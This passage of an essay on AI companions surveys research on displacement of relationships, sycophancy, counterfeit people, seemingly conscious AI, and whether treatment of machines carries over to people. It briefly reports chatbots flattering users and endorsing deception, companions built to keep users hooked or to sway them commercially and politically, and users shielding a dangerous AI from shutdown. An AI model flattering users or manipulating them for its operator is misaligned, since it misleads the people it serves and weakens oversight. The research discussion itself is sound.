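To test for displacement, researchers need to know how users spent their time before they had a companion. Surveys that return to the same users could show what changed. If people who had been seeing friends or going on dates did less of it after taking up a companion than similar people without one, that would support the hypothesis. Evidence that users had mostly given up television instead would count against it. Testing whether AI companions shrink the pool of people available to meet requires evidence about people who don't use chatbots. If the pool is shrinking, they should find it harder to meet anyone in places where many others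 have AI partners than in similar places where few do.

### Leventov's age limit

In 2023 Roman Leventov argued that AI romantic partners urgently needed regulation. He was about 75% confident that their rapid, unregulated growth would do huge harm to society, comparable to the harm from unregulated social media. He said that he was not a psychologist and invited experts to rebut him.

Leventov's main scenario concerns a man between 16 and 25 who is having no success with dating. He tries an AI girlfriend because his friends say it is more fun than pornography, becomes attached and stops looking for anyone else. After a year he feels that he is missing out on real life, but he needs another six months before he can face dating. Real women then seem slow to reply and rather ordinary. A few years later he goes back to the chatbot, which has improved, and accepts that he won't have children.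 Leventov thought that enough users would end up like this to reduce the number of couples and births, though he didn't claim that all would. He thought that defenders of the technology should have to show that it wouldn't have this effect.

He wanted to stop companies from taking on new users under 30. He would have made exceptions for people with a condition that could make them dangerous to a human partner, and for people whose psychotherapist recommended an AI partner. He chose 30 because he believed that the brain is still maturing until 25 and that most men don't find out what partners they could attract until they are nearly 30. He would still have allowed AI friends that weren't romantic.

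Several readers replied angrily. One had known since about age 16 what sort of family they wanted, and resented officials obstructing it for 14 years. Others said that a falling birth rate doesn't entitle a state to push people into having children they don't want, and that people can raise children together without being in love. Another objected that the plan would keep frustrated young men frustrated for everyone else's benefit, when nobody proposes taking romantic novels away from young women. Some people will never find a partner and would lose the only substitute available, and others would stay in relationships they ought to leave, for fear of being alone.

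Leventov answered that banning companies from selling heroin doesn't take away anyone's basic freedoms, and neither would banning them from selling AI partners. A reader who agreed with him added that a company with a research department devoted to hooking its customers works against their free will. But the comparison with heroin works only if AI partners are about as bad for people as heroin, which is what he had to show. His ban would also certainly hurt people who are lonely now, while the benefit to people who might have met them later is uncertain. And his point about the brain supports an age limit of 25, not 30.

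Birth rates in most rich countries were falling long before people could date chatbots, so a further fall would be poor evidence for Leventov's argument. A better test would be to follow young men who say they want a partner and see whether those who try an AI one are less likely to be in a relationship five years later than similar men who don't. If they were at least as likely to be in one, his main claim would be wrong.

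### Practice with someone who never objects

A man who talks mostly to a chatbot gets plenty of practice at describing his feelings but almost none at waiting his turn, apologising or noticing that someone is bored. If he gets worse at these things, the people around him will suffer, and he may not notice.

Less flattery might not be enough to prevent this. Knox and colleagues distinguish sycophancy from what they call unconditional amiability, where a chatbot corrects its user's mistakes and refuses harmful requests but never shows anger or dislike, however the user behaves. They suspect that unconditional amiability also does harm, because people learn how to behave partly from others getting annoyed with them.

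The evidence about flattery is better. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving someone or breaking the law. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single interaction with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and put it right, so the other person involved may never get an apology.

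Cheng and colleagues measured people's willingness, and a drop in willingness isn't yet a loss of skill, because someone can know how to apologise and not feel like it. The effect might wear off by the next morning, or it might become a habit in someone who has such conversations every day.

Chatbots could also teach social skills. Knox and colleagues suggest that people could use them to rehearse difficult conversations. They also cite a study in which volunteers giving emotional support wrote more empathetic messages with an AI system's help. But the volunteers might write just as they did before once the help was gone.

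Researchers could randomly assign people to several months with an agreeable AI companion, one that sometimes objects, or none. Strangers who didn't know the assignments could then talk to each participant and rate how well he listened. Participants' ratings of their own social skills would be a bad test, since someone who has stopped noticing that he bores people will report no problem. If the agreeable companion's users were rated worst, that would strongly support the worry. If they did as well as everyone else, or if shy people improved, the worry would be hard to maintain, at least for adults. Children still learning these skills would need a separate study.

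### Counterfeit people

In May 2023 the philosopher Daniel Dennett published an essay in *The Atlantic* about "counterfeit people", AI systems that can pass for human online. Forged banknotes cheat the people who end up with them, but enough forgeries also make people suspicious of genuine notes. In the extracts reproduced in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, Dennett predicted enormous damage to human trust even if people learn to expose the fakes. He also feared for democracy, because such systems could exploit people's anxieties and persuade them to support policies that made them even easier to manipulate. Other people might stop paying attention. He wanted governments to outlaw making counterfeit people and passing them on. Developers would add a watermark, like the pattern that protects banknotes from copying, and anyone who disabled it would face "horrific penalties".

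In *Counterfeit digital persons*, Schliesser (2023) calls Dennett's essay alarmist. Some philosophers also thought it conflicted with Dennett's earlier work. For decades he had held that it is reasonable to treat a thing as having beliefs when doing so helps to predict what it will do. This seems to apply to a good chatbot, so they asked what made one counterfeit. One answer in the discussion at Daily Nous, which seems right, was that Dennett had never equated having beliefs with being a person. A chatbot might have beliefs in his sense, but this wouldn't entitle a company to pass it off as a person.

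Most AI companions aren't counterfeit in this way, because their users know what they are. *Chatbots Are Not People*, a report by the American consumer group Public Citizen, stretches the term to cover them, arguing that even a clearly labelled chatbot can trick people into believing there is a sentient mind behind it. That may be true, but it is a different problem. A banknote marked "specimen" isn't a forgery, however realistic it looks. Dennett's worry applies much better to an undisclosed chatbot on a dating site, which makes users suspicious of every real person who writes to them afterwards.

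If he was right, people should become slower to trust strangers online as undisclosed chatbots multiply, and reliable labels should restore some of that trust. He was wrong, or at least too gloomy, if people adjust as they did to junk email, when they learned to ignore unknown senders but still trusted people they knew.

### Machines that seem to suffer

Someone can know that a companion is software and still believe that it suffers. Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, worries about this belief. In *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (2025), he describes "seemingly conscious AI", which would show all the outward signs of consciousness without being conscious. He says it would need, among other things, fluent language, an empathetic personality, a long memory, consistent claims about its own experiences, and apparent desires that it acts on. He thought developers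 could build it with existing techniques and others that would mature within two or three years.

Suleyman expects some users to campaign on behalf of AI systems that seem conscious. His newspaper column *Seemingly conscious AI is coming* (2025) mentions demands for AI rights and even citizenship. He fears this would divide societies already quarrelling over rights and distract them from people and animals. Some people already believed that chatbots were sentient before the column appeared. Public Citizen reports that Replika was getting messages almost every day from users who thought their companions were sentient. In 2022 Google fired the engineer Blake Lemoine, who had gone public with his concern for its chatbot LaMDA. According to Knox and colleagues, he had also sought a lawyer for it.

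Knox and colleagues add a danger they call the empathic shutdown problem. Users might refuse to switch off an AI system even if they believed it was dangerous, much as some parents hide a son from the police. Safety researchers usually ask whether the system itself would let people switch it off.

Suleyman wants companies to build AI that never claims to have feelings and that sometimes reminds users what it is. He writes in his essay's closing passage, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, that AI must not arouse empathy "by claiming it suffers". This is sensible advice for a company that would otherwise add such claims to keep people talking. But Suleyman says both that claims about AI suffering will be very hard to rebut and that AIs cannot be people or moral beings, and he can't be sure of both. If a chatbot did suffer, training it to deny this would not resolve the moral problem.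 Animal rights also divide people, but hardly anyone concludes that farmers should breed animals that don't show pain. Knox and colleagues deal with this better. They would also keep displays of fear and suffering out of companions by default, but they make an exception where the designers genuinely believe that the system deserves protection.

Trials can vary what a chatbot says about its feelings and measure what users come to believe. Those beliefs would harm other people only if they changed how users act. Evidence for Suleyman's warning would include users who gave less to charities for people or animals, fell out with their families over a chatbot's rights, or stopped a company from withdrawing a dangerous system. The warning would be weaker if people who sympathized with their chatbots were just as generous to everyone else, which is possible because compassion may not be limited.

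### Who the companion works for

Suppose the company that runs the widower's chatbot starts taking money from a hearing aid maker. One night the chatbot mentions, gently as usual, that he seems to be missing things lately. If a salesman came to the door, his daughter might step in, but he is alone when he talks to the chatbot at ten at night, and he has told it about his wife.

Public Citizen quotes a lawyer at the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer-protection agency, who wrote of firms' interest in "tapping into unearned human trust". Firms could also use that trust for political ends. Knox and colleagues mention an instruction to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, that restricted what it said about Musk and Donald Trump. If a companion had 20 million users, a change in wording that swayed 1% of them would sway 200,000 people, possibly without anyone outside the company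 knowing.

Companies that make companions could have a large influence without intending to. People pick up much of their sense of what is decent or ridiculous from friends, who got it from their own friends. Knox and colleagues worry that if companions take over part of this role, values will change more slowly and people will hear less about each other's troubles. Users might become more alike if all companions give similar answers, or each might grow odd in their own way if companions are very agreeable. Knox and colleagues doubt that these effects would cancel out.

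Sotala used to think that competition would make companies treat their users well. In 2023 he argued that people stayed on Facebook because their friends were there, whereas chatbot users could leave as easily as they could quit a bad computer game. He could imagine companions that encouraged users to look for human partners and helped them succeed. The reader who had warned of a shrinking pool replied that companies have more to gain from keeping people hooked.

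In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its model GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. Sotala became more pessimistic after reading about its thousands of rave reviews. People who waste hours on Facebook often know it and are a little ashamed, but he now thought a surprisingly large number of people might sincerely believe a flattering chatbot was good for them. If so, neither shame nor competition would do much to stop such chatbots.

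Some products do encourage contact between people. Knox and colleagues describe ElliQ, a tabletop robot that helps older people make video calls to their families, and Pengu, an app in which two people look after a virtual pet together. A companion could also say "Enjoy your time with friends!" when its user goes out, instead of acting hurt. To find out whether this works, researchers should count visits and phone calls, because users can talk to a chatbot about calling their family without ever doing it. If such companions kept their customers and did as well commercially as those that pressure users to stay, Sotala's earlier optimism would be more justified. Fears about company power would be more justified if documents showed firms selling influence over users, or if people followed a companion's suggestion much more often than the same suggestion from a search engine.

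### Novels, radio and television

In the eighteenth century people worried about reading addiction, and according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Technology in Context*, some feared that the young would copy the risky behaviour in *Gulliver's Travels*. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime and horror on the radio and at the cinema. Many consumed it, she wrote, "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink". Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, notes that many parents would now be delighted to find their children listening to a radio play. After radio, people worried about television, and then about online games and social media.

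Orben describes a cycle in which the public becomes alarmed by a new technology and politicians hand the problem to scientists. The scientists treat the technology as unlike any before it and start almost from nothing, so they are still working when the next one arrives and everyone's attention moves on. Evidence that appears in the meantime may not calm anyone. A large study published in 1961 found that television did not make children more aggressive, but an American task force later named television violence as a major contributor to violence in society.

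Concern about a technology seems to depend heavily on how familiar people are with it. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* reports that people with personal experience of a technology are less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* suggests that some current concerns about AI may fade with familiarity, as earlier concerns about portable cameras did.

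All this is a good reason to distrust alarm, including one's own, but a weaker reason to think that nothing is wrong, because worry can fade even when the loss was real. Socrates complained that writing would make people forgetful. He may well have been right, since few people can now recite an epic, but readers decided that books were worth the loss. Worry about AI companions could fade too, because if everyone had grown up with them, hardly anyone could say what friendship had been like without them.

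Orben doesn't tell people to stop worrying. She complains that research is too slow to help governments make technologies safer. She quotes the writer Gruenberg, who in 1935 listed earlier inventions that had alarmed parents, including the telephone, the comic strip, the cheap paperback and the car. Cars went on to kill millions of people, and would have killed many more if nobody had campaigned for seat belts.

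## How people treat machines, and whether it changes how they treat people

A companion could affect other people even if its user sees them as often as before. Suppose the widower gets into the habit of swearing at his chatbot when it muddles a football score, and it apologises however nasty he is. Nobody else hears him, and the chatbot very probably feels nothing. But he might start to treat his carer the same way when she makes a mistake.

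### Kant's dog

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant thought that people have duties only to beings who can reason. On his view, a man who shoots his faithful old dog because it can no longer work doesn't wrong the dog. Kant still condemned the man, because he believed that people who are cruel to animals become harder on human beings. Philosophers call the duty not to treat the dog cruelly an indirect duty, because people owe it to humanity rather than to the dog.

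Kate Darling, who studies robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied Kant's reasoning to machines. *Anthropomorphized AI as Capitalist Agents* (Renzullo, 2019) describes her discussion of laws against abusing social robots, similar to those against cruelty to animals. People tend to treat a robot as alive because it shares their physical space, moves in ways they can't predict and gives signs of feeling. Darling argued that people who abuse it anyway may get used to being brutal and lose some of their sympathy for each other. Only the last of these three causes applies to a chatbot, because it has no body, but it gives signs of feeling far better than the robot dogs and dinosaurs Darling was writing about.

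Renzullo sides with two critics, Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio, who reply that animals suffer and robots only appear to. This difference is relevant because someone who beats a dog has to learn to ignore real pain, which someone who kicks a robot doesn't, as long as he remembers what it is. But it matters less than it seems to, since Kant didn't think that the man wronged his dog either. Johnson and Verdicchio's more important objection is that nobody has shown that abusing robots makes people treat each other worse. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) points out that the worry depends on the empirical hypothesis that how people treat AI carries over to how they treat each other, and that if this is true, people have a reason to treat AI decently even if no AI is conscious.

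The computer scientist Joanna Bryson takes nearly the opposite view to Darling's. In her 2010 essay "Robots Should Be Slaves", she argued that robots are tools that people design, own and remain responsible for. In her view, treating robots as persons wastes care that people need and lets manufacturers shift the blame for what they build. Bryson wasn't recommending cruelty. Someone who agrees with her could accept that kicking a very lifelike robot is bad for the person who kicks it, and conclude that companies should make robots less lifelike.

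In a 2021 article, Robert Sparrow, the critic of robot dogs, argued that cruelty to a robot can show that someone has a vice, whatever its consequences, while kindness to a robot doesn't show that they have a virtue. One argument for this is that a man who enjoys making a robot scream is enjoying the idea of someone in pain, which is ugly even if nobody is being hurt. Kindness involves seeing what somebody needs, and a robot has no needs of that sort, so a man who comforts one has made a mistake, however gentle he is. If Sparrow is right, the widower's swearing might count against him even if he is never short with his carer, though it doesn't show much about him if he swears at the chatbot just as he would at a stuck drawer.

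Public opinion fits the indirect-duty argument quite well. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 American adults to rate ways of using and treating AI from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Thanking an AI assistant scored 6.01, the highest of all 100 items, and apologising to one for confusing instructions scored 5.25. Being consistently rude to a voice assistant scored 2.82, but deleting a companion that expresses feelings and asks not to be "killed" scored 4.75, on the acceptable side of the scale. This suggests that people dislike what constant rudeness does to a person, or what it reveals about them, since concern for the machine would probably make them object more to deletion than to insults. Each participant rated only a dozen items, though, so about 70 people judged each one.

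### Are people polite to computers?

Darling's argument depends on people responding socially to machines. In 1994, Clifford Nass and colleagues had Stanford students take a short lesson from a desktop computer, which then tested them and displayed messages praising its own teaching. Some students rated the computer's performance on the same machine, and others on an identical one in another room. People usually rate someone more kindly when that person asks than when a third party does, and the students seemed to extend this courtesy to the computer. Those who answered on the machine that had taught them gave it an average rating of 5.6, compared with 4.5 from those who answered on the other one. Each group had only ten students, but the result became the foundation of a theory called "computers are social actors" (CASA), which holds that people apply social rules to computers automatically,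 without believing that computers have feelings.

Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 young adults in the Netherlands and found an average of 5.7 on both machines. Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new. In the early 1990s, hardly anyone had used a computer that commented on their work, but such computers are now familiar.

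Heyselaar also mentions that participants may have been polite on both computers because people now assume that computers are connected, so they may have thought an answer typed next door would reach the first machine anyway. Both Dutch averages are close to the polite score of 5.6 from 1994 and well above the franker 4.5. This is weak evidence, because Dutch students in 2022 may simply be more generous than the Stanford students were, but the replication doesn't quite show that politeness to computers has disappeared.

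*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that the theory still applies to chatbots, because they are new and give much stronger social cues than desktop computers. That seems likely, but if Heyselaar is right about novelty, the effect should fade for chatbots too, and people who grow up with them may be no more polite to them than to other machines.

A much larger body of evidence suggests that people treat machines like people in some ways but not others. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, reviewed 162 studies comparing how people treated machine and human partners that performed equally well. People relied on the machines about as much as on the humans, and shared about as much personal information with them. But they were less helpful and generous to the machines,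 by about 0.65 standard deviations, and showed less moral concern, such as guilt, by about 0.38. These two estimates come from only nine and eight studies, respectively.

People may confide in a machine as they would in a person without feeling that they owe it much in return. This is a concern with AI companions because a user could get months of practice at being close to someone without having to be considerate.

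A chatbot's design can make people more considerate towards it. In *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had 244 people label pictures with a chatbot that got the first twelve right and the last eight wrong, and then apologised. People gave the chatbot more emotional support, and were more willing to help it improve, if it had a human identity or used emotional language. Companion chatbots usually have both features. On Bryson's view this is a reason for concern, because the users were sympathising with a product that was failing to do its job.

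### People who hurt robots and people who watch

Some people abuse even machines with human features. Naggita (2026), in *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives*, describes a 2015 study by Brščić and colleagues, who watched children in a shopping mall block a patrolling robot's path, call it an idiot and hit it. Unsupervised children seem to do this most. The behaviour looks a lot like bullying, but the study can't show whether those children also bullied classmates, or whether they abused the robot instead of a classmate.

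It is hard to know how often adults do anything similar. Lima and Morisseau (2025), in *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*, point out that Apple, Amazon and Google don't publish what their customers say to voice assistants. In much of the published research, researchers type the insults themselves and record the replies. Some users' insults are surely jokes. People evidently enjoy add-ons, made by amateur developers, that let Alexa insult its users and make belching noises.

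Lima and Morisseau also discuss a study of a chatbot called Jabberwacky, whose users insulted it far more than people insult each other in conversation. The researchers concluded that the users knew their words were harmless. The finding doesn't fit either side's view well, because the users were less polite to Jabberwacky than they would have been to a person, yet they also made sexual remarks to it, which people don't do with a car or a toaster.

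Watching someone abuse a robot upsets people. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 201 American adults to watch one of three videos, each about 35 seconds long. In the first, a man breaks the legs off a spider-like robot. In the second, people kick a two-legged robot until it falls over, and in the third, people hit and taunt a humanoid robot. Viewers reported more anger about the two-legged robot (4.19) and the humanoid (4.12) than about the spider (3.04). But the type of abuse also differed between the videos, so the robots' appearance may not explain the whole difference. The study didn't include a video of a human victim, but Yang and colleagues cite brain-scanning research in which people responded similarly to the mistreatment of a robot and of a human, though more strongly to the human's.

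We can learn more about the indirect-duty argument from the viewers' comments than from their anger. One thought that breaking the spider's legs was "no big deal" because it couldn't feel pain. Others felt sad and called their sadness irrational. As the robots became more human-like, people said less about damaged property and more about what sort of person would do such a thing. As Sparrow describes, they were judging someone's character from an act that hurt nobody.

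Parents seem to reason the same way. In a 2022 study, Naggita and colleagues asked 332 American parents to watch a young woman lose a guessing game to a robot, a smart speaker or a tablet, and to imagine that she was their child. In some videos she gave up quietly, and in others she swore at the device, shook it or slammed it down. The parents' concern averaged 4.15 out of 5 when she was aggressive and 3.02 when she wasn't. It was about the same whether she played against the robot (3.69) or the speaker (3.73). It was slightly lower for the tablet (3.37), but the difference wasn't statistically reliable.

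Parents who were concerned mostly mentioned the child's impatience, loss of temper or rudeness, which suggests that they were more worried about the child than the device. Many might have reacted the same way if she had thrown a tennis racket. The study shows that parents share Kant's worry about cruelty, or something like it, but not that they are right, because it included no observations of children.

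### What people do a few minutes later

Several recent experiments have looked for carry-over effects in adults. In *How Human Is AI?*, Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026) recruited American employees who supervised other people. The participants had ChatGPT draft a public statement for a toy company whose product had made children ill, then asked it for advice on a moral dilemma. The researchers randomly assigned them to praise the chatbot's answers, to blame it and tell it to be ashamed, to express anger, or to stay neutral. Afterwards, everyone had five minutes to reply to an imaginary subordinate, Jamie, who had forgotten a safety-critical step in testing a product. To catch replies written by a chatbot, the researchers hid an instruction in white text to use the word "oblivious", and they excluded 19 emails that contained it.

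That left 151 emails. Two raters who didn't know the assignments scored each from 1 to 5 for negative emotion. Emails from people who had blamed ChatGPT averaged 2.21, and those from people who had praised it averaged 1.38, a large difference of about 0.7 SD. The blaming group's emails were also more hostile (2.08 against 1.21) and expressed more disappointment.

The only difference Bernays and colleagues report for the emails is between people who blamed ChatGPT and people who praised it. They don't report that either group differed from the neutral one, so perhaps praising ChatGPT made people kinder to Jamie, and blaming it didn't make them nastier. They also report no difference for the people who expressed anger, which is odd if hostility in general carries over. Blaming ChatGPT for poor work is very similar to blaming Jamie for poor work, and the participants had just been practising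 the phrases. People who had spent ten minutes writing stern letters to an imaginary plumber might have written to Jamie in the same tone.

In other experiments, people behaved worse after dealing with a machine even though nobody had asked them to be rude to it. Tey, Mazar and colleagues (2024), in *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots*, recruited 1,261 people for two experiments. Each participant worked with a partner for two and a half minutes to write a funny caption for a photo. Some thought the partner was an AI and others thought it was a person called Alex, but it was always the language model GPT-4. Everyone then rated a caption supposedly written by another participant, "Im bearly full!", from 1 to 10. People who thought they had worked with an AI rated it 0.21 to 0.24 standard deviations lower. They had also been more demanding and less warm towards their partner,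 though no less polite.

Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, found something similar with 4,171 Americans playing the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. Both do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each can gain by betraying the other. Participants played ten rounds with a program, which some believed was a bot and others believed was a person. Then they played ten more with a new partner who really was a person. In the first experiment, those who thought they had played a bot had about half the odds of cooperating with the new partner (an odds ratio of 0.48) compared with those who thought they had played a person. Someone who would otherwise have cooperated 60% of the time would then cooperate about 42% of the time.

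In that experiment, both new partners came from the same condition, so two people who had just played bots could have provoked each other. Harrell and Traeger removed this problem in their second experiment by pairing people regardless of whom they had played before, and they still found carry-over effects.

These experiments are large and their plans were registered in advance, so they are better evidence than the emails to Jamie. But they compared a machine only with a human partner, and had no group that sat alone for a few minutes before the second task. They therefore can't show whether talking to a machine makes people harsher or talking to a person makes them kinder. The difference matters for someone like the widower. If machines make people harsher, his late-night chats may make him harsher to his carer, even if he never swears in them. If human company makes people kinder, the chats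 do harm only when they replace time with a person, which they don't at an hour when nobody else is available.

The effects may also be very brief. Everyone did the second task right after the first, and Tey and colleagues say they don't know how long the harshness lasts. They suggest a "cool down" period might help before someone who has been working with an AI makes an important judgement about a person.

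### Seeing a mind in the machine

In *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence*, Guingrich and Graziano (2024) offer a theory of why people's treatment of machines carries over to their treatment of other people. Much as in the three-factor theory of anthropomorphism, a human-like chatbot activates the user's schema, or mental model, of a human mind, often without the user noticing. What the user learns to do with the chatbot then affects how he behaves whenever that schema is active, including with people. The theory predicts that the more conscious someone thinks a chatbot is, the more his treatment of it will carry over.

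The theory allows for two opposite effects. A man who shouts at a chatbot might get the anger out of his system and shout less at his family, which Guingrich and Graziano call relief. Or he might get used to shouting and do it more, which is called practice. The designer Michal Luria has proposed making machines for relief, including a cushion that shakes when someone stabs it with tools. Guingrich and Graziano doubt that such machines would help, because research on catharsis has found that venting anger doesn't reduce later aggression and can increase it. That research is a good reason not to sell chatbots for venting anger, but it isn't strong evidence for practice, because venting at a chatbot might not change how people treat each other.

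The adult experiments don't fit the theory very well. If carry-over happens because people see a mind in the machine, then dealing with what they think is a mere program shouldn't change how they treat people. But in the caption and prisoner's dilemma experiments, believing that the partner was a machine made people less generous afterwards. Guingrich and Graziano themselves describe an earlier experiment with 184 people that had a similar result. Participants who had played a video game with a helpful partner gave less to a stranger afterwards if they thought the partner was a computer. Perhaps there are two mechanisms. People may transfer specific habits from a machine that seems human, and they may also stop being considerate with a machine and take a while to start again.

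The second mechanism would be a problem for Bryson. She recommends treating chatbots as tools, which is roughly what people in the caption experiment did just before they marked a stranger down. But other experiments support her. The marketing researchers Hye-young Kim and Ann McGill found that after people encountered machines that seemed to have emotional and social abilities, they saw human beings as slightly less human and were more willing to mistreat them. Kim and McGill call this AI-induced dehumanization. Their explanation is that when a machine seems nearly human, people's ideas of humans and machines move closer together, so human beings seem a little more like machines. If so, being kind to a chatbot wouldn't protect anyone, because the harm would come from thinking of it as a sort of person.

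So it isn't clear whether being polite to a chatbot or making a point of remembering that it's only software is the safer policy. The chatbot's own behaviour may matter more than either. Harrell and Traeger programmed some of the first partners in their experiment to play tit for tat, copying whatever the other player did last. People who had played with these partners cooperated more with the next person than people whose partner had chosen at random, and this was equally true for supposed bots and supposed humans. Partners that always cooperated also had a good effect. It seemed smaller, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure of the difference. Most AI companions resemble the partner that always cooperates. One that occasionally objected to bad treatment might teach its user more, and it would also be less likely to take the user's side in every quarrel.

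### Children and voice assistants

If practice with machines forms habits, the effect should be easiest to see in children, who are still learning how to talk to people and have plenty of opportunity to practise on machines. In interviews for *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings* (2023), some children admitted being rude to a smart speaker, for example by telling it to shut up when it wouldn't stop a song. A few of them thought this was wrong. One girl, making the same argument as Kant, said "It's not nice to practise being not nice".

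Guingrich and Graziano rely heavily on a study that followed 18 families with a voice assistant for an average of 58 weeks, far longer than any of the adult experiments, using interviews and recordings. The researchers reported that the aggressive tone of shouted commands "often unintentionally seeps into children's conversations with friends and family". One parent said that if he didn't listen, his son would start shouting, because shouting worked on Google. But small children shouted at parents who weren't listening before voice assistants existed, and without a comparison group of similar families who didn't own one, it is impossible to say how much of the shouting came from the device. The parents may also have been looking for an effect they had read about.

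*AI and Consciousness* (2026) cites an experiment by Hiniker and colleagues (2021) as further evidence. Children talked to an animated assistant that sometimes spoke very slowly, and were taught to speed it up by saying "bungo". When a parent later spoke slowly, many of the children said "bungo" to the parent, but far fewer said it to a researcher who did the same. The habit did carry over from a machine to people, but selectively, and the children seem to have treated it partly as a family joke. Children who are this selective may also know not to bark orders at a teacher.

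Children may also carry habits from living things to machines. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) mentions a study in which children with a pet dog treated robot dogs better than other children did. Looking after a dog may have taught them to be gentle, or families that get dogs may have gentler children to begin with.

The same problem affects any comparison between people who are nice to machines and people who are nasty to them. Lima and Morisseau describe research by Strait and colleagues, who found that people who were abusive about robots on Twitter were also more abusive in their other tweets. Strait and colleagues' explanation was that antisocial people are antisocial in general. If they are right, a man's friends could learn something about him from his rudeness to a chatbot, as Sparrow thinks, without the rudeness making him any worse.

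Companies have already acted on the assumption that manners toward machines carry over to people. Amazon and Google added features that encourage children to say "please" to their assistants, and other firms have made add-ons that scold adults for sexist insults. Lima and Morisseau think the scolding could backfire, because people who feel that a machine is trying to control them may do the opposite. Praising a child for saying "please" seems less likely to annoy anyone, and it takes so little effort that it would be a reasonable precaution even on weak evidence.

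### Violent video games

Psychologists have spent decades studying a similar question, whether playing violent video games makes people treat others worse. In a typical experiment, students played a violent or a peaceful game for about 15 minutes and then could be unpleasant to a stranger, for instance by choosing how loud a noise to blast at him. Many experiments found that the violent game made people a little nastier. Critics replied that blasting someone with noise is very different from assaulting him, and that the effect might wear off within hours.

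Longer studies found weaker effects or none. Kühn and colleagues (2018) had adults play *Grand Theft Auto V* or the peaceful game *The Sims 3* every day for two months, while a third group played neither, and found no increase in aggression. Prescott, Sargent and Hull (2018) combined 24 studies that followed about 17,000 young people over time. They found that those who played violent games more became slightly more physically aggressive, but researchers still disagree about whether such a small effect is real or matters.

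Lima and Morisseau use this history to cast doubt on the idea that insulting an assistant makes people abusive. The history is a fair reason not to rely on experiments like the one with Jamie, which measured what people did within minutes. Longer studies changed the argument about games, and researchers have hardly begun to do similar studies of chatbots. Guingrich and Graziano's 21-day Replika trial lasted long enough for a habit to form, but it relied on users' reports of their own social lives.

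But the comparison with video games may be too reassuring. Little that a player does in *Grand Theft Auto* resembles what he does at work. Someone who tells a chatbot that its draft is a disgrace is using words he might send to a junior colleague, perhaps on the same screen a minute later, so the habit could easily carry over. It may be less likely to carry over for the widower, who types to the chatbot but talks to his carer. If he has been swearing at the chatbot since January and she hasn't noticed any change in him, that is better evidence about his manners than anything he could report himself.

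## Trials that compare chatbots with people and other pastimes

Randomised trials can test whether talking to a chatbot relieves loneliness, but it is hard to choose what to compare the chatbot with. A widower who talks to a chatbot because he is lonely might otherwise spend the evening watching television, brooding about his wife or ringing the brother he fell out with. The chatbot could easily do him more good than brooding and less good than the phone call, so the same chatbot can look helpful in one trial and useless in another.

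Researchers also have to choose when to ask participants how they feel, because a person may feel better right after a chat but be just as lonely two months later as before.

### Fifteen minutes with Jessie

People usually feel less lonely right after talking to a chatbot. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) describes six studies of this effect, which Harvard Business School partly funded. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, De Freitas got the idea while working on a business-school case about Replika, whose investors told him that it made its users less lonely.

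The researchers began with chat records and app reviews. About 20% of Replika's reviews mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of ChatGPT's. Replika reviewers who mentioned loneliness rated the app higher than those who didn't (4.7 stars against 4.0), but people it didn't help may have deleted it without leaving a review.

In April 2023 the team ran an experiment with 601 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Everyone rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after a 15-minute session. Some chatted with Jessie, a chatbot that ran on GPT-3 with instructions to be creative, interesting and very talkative. Others chatted with another participant, watched YouTube or did nothing. A fifth group also chatted with Jessie, but the team told them beforehand that they would be talking to a person.

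| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatbot posing as a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Loneliness fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation after a chat with either Jessie or a person. De Freitas and colleagues concluded that the chatbot worked as well as a person and better than YouTube, but the groups were too small to establish either claim. By the published figures, the true benefit of talking to a person could be anywhere from about 1 to 13 points, and the gap between Jessie and YouTube could be chance. The evidence that Jessie worked better than doing nothing is much stronger. The person was also a stranger paid three dollars to chat, so the experiment provides little evidence of how Jessie compares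 with a friend.

The researchers dropped about half of the participants for failing a question about what they had just rated. The question was confusing, and the results held when the researchers put those people back in.

The large fall in loneliness among people who took Jessie for a person is hard to interpret, because only 37% of those who heard the cover story believed it and the analysis left out the rest. The believers had in effect selected themselves, and they started out lonelier than people in the other groups. People who knew that Jessie was a chatbot also felt less lonely, so momentary relief from loneliness apparently doesn't depend on the delusion that worried Sparrow.

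### Feeling heard

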